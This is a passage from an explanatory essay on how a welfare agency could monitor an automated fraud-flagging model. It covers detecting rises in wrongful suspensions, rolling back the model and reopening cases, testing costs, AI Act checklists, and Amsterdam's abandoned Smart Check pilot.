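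*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) formalises this trade-off with a method that limits the chance of a false alarm and is designed to detect a harmful shift quickly.

The regions are harder to monitor. Each has about 825 honest checks a month, so even a rate of 2 per 1,000 would produce only one or two wrongful suspensions. The agency has to combine many months of data before it can tell whether a region's rate is too high or the result is just chance. The monthly alarm therefore in effect monitors only the national average, although the requirement covers every region.

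These calculations also assume that errors are independent, but one corrupted file from an employer could cause 30 wrongful suspensions at once. Pan and colleagues illustrate the effect using 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when test cars in California left autonomous mode. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to be falling by about 2% a month. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and after allowing for this, the researchers could not distinguish the trend from no change. They concluded that the honest response was to keep monitoring rather than report progress. Cruise's rate was falling by about 7% a month, and that trend was still distinguishable from no change after the same adjustment.

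### Stopping the system and reopening decisions

When the alarm goes off, the agency has to protect people before it knows the cause. It could respond in this order:

1. Stop new suspensions in the affected region, or everywhere if the fault may be general, and keep paying people.
2. Return to the previous version if an update caused the fault. This is rollback. It won't help if the outside world has changed, because the old version will probably fail on the new wage reports too.
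3. Find the date when the fault began, which may be long before the alarm.
4. Restore payments to everyone suspended since then and reopen their cases, without waiting for them to appeal.
5. Test the repaired system as a new version.

Suppose the rate doubled to 2 per 1,000 three months before anyone noticed. If reviewers upheld every correct flag, the agency suspended about 275 people in that time, of whom about 50 were honest. It can't yet tell which 50, so it has to reopen all 275 cases. Some fraudulent people will receive money in the meantime. But if a wrongful suspension counts as four missed frauds, 50 wrongful suspensions are almost as bad as 225 missed frauds, and the extra payments do less harm than that because they last only a few weeks, while a missed fraud lasts longer.

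All of this requires the agency to record the model version, the inputs, the score, the reviewer's decision and the reason for it each time a decision is made. Without these records, the agency can't identify the people whom a faulty version affected and has to rely on appeals.

### Current practice

Many organisations skip even basic tests. Rotterdam told reporters that it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

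There is also little guidance on monitoring. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of 39 sources, found that a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. It found only one guideline, which gave limited advice on what to measure and how. Pan and colleagues note that public collections of AI incidents rarely record how often the systems ran. Without that information, researchers can study the causes of failures but can't calculate a failure rate.

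Punzi and colleagues provide the most detailed questions, having turned the AI Act's requirements for recruitment systems into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. They ask the provider what numerical threshold corresponds to an appropriate level of robustness, and why. They also ask whether the test sample is large enough when broken down by group, and whether the system suspends itself when risk passes a set level. Another question, which may be the most important for a rejected applicant, is what happens to applications the system has already processed when someone halts it because of a malfunction.

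The questions are a good way to find gaps, but a company could set a lenient threshold, justify it at length, and still have a complete file. The researchers developed the questions with a bank's staff but without job applicants, and have not yet tested them in user studies. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, warn that organisations have incentives to underestimate risk when there is room for discretion. That is a strong reason to have somebody outside the project set the threshold, or at least approve it before anyone sees the test results.

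### What it costs

For the fictional agency, reviewers would have to handle about 1,770 files for each full test, which at two hours per file is roughly two years of work for one person. The agency could afford this for yearly updates but not for monthly ones. By comparison, Amsterdam, which had around 35,000 welfare recipients, expected Smart Check to save €2.4 million a year. The cost of testing gives an agency a reason to postpone updates, including ones that would fix a fault. Testing only the parts that an update could affect would cost less, but the agency might misjudge which parts those are.

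Spending more on testing can't make up for a small number of recipients. An agency with 5,000 recipients in ten regions has about 500 in each. Even if the model made no errors in a region, that would show only that the error rate there was below 6 per 1,000. The agency could combine its results with those of other agencies that use the same system and have similar recipients. Otherwise it can't show that it meets the requirement, and it should use the model for something less harmful, such as choosing whom to ask for a payslip.

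### The case for not automating

Caetano and colleagues advise organisations to ask whether they should use AI for a decision at all before asking how to use it. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, concluded that the city should not. It persuaded the city to remove age and other variables from the Smart Check model, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the model affected fundamental rights and was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

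The low base rate of fraud is a serious problem, because at 3% even the fictional fraud check would be wrong about nearly two-thirds of the people it flagged. However, Smart Check also looked for major errors in applications, which are probably more common than fraud, so the 3% figure alone isn't enough to judge how often its flags were wrong.

People make mistakes too, and Amsterdam took the unusual step of measuring its caseworkers' mistakes. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, and caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Before the pilot, the city claimed in the Dutch government's algorithm register that its model selected applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. If that had been true, more people would have faced needless investigations without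 the model.

But the pilot didn't support the claim, and the city concluded that Smart Check was neither fair nor effective enough. An organisation can't answer criticism of its model by claiming that its staff make more mistakes unless it has measured those mistakes. The comparison also matters for opponents of automation, because after Amsterdam scrapped Smart Check, it still had caseworkers whose biases it had just documented.

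Another objection is that even a model that made fewer mistakes wouldn't let people explain their circumstances to somebody with the power to act on them. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients in Amsterdam, fears that officials will "hide themselves behind digital walls". Caetano and colleagues point out that automation removes the discretion that frontline staff use when a rule doesn't fit someone's situation. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that discrimination can only really be established after it has happened, and suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

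These objections are strongest for decisions that take away something a person needs and can't easily get back. They are much weaker for automatic approvals, which leave the applicant nothing to contest. An agency could therefore let software approve straightforward claims and request missing documents, but suspend payments only after an official has heard from the recipient. This would cost more than automating the whole process. Officials would still make mistakes, so the limit of 1 wrongful suspension per 1,000 should apply to their decisions too.
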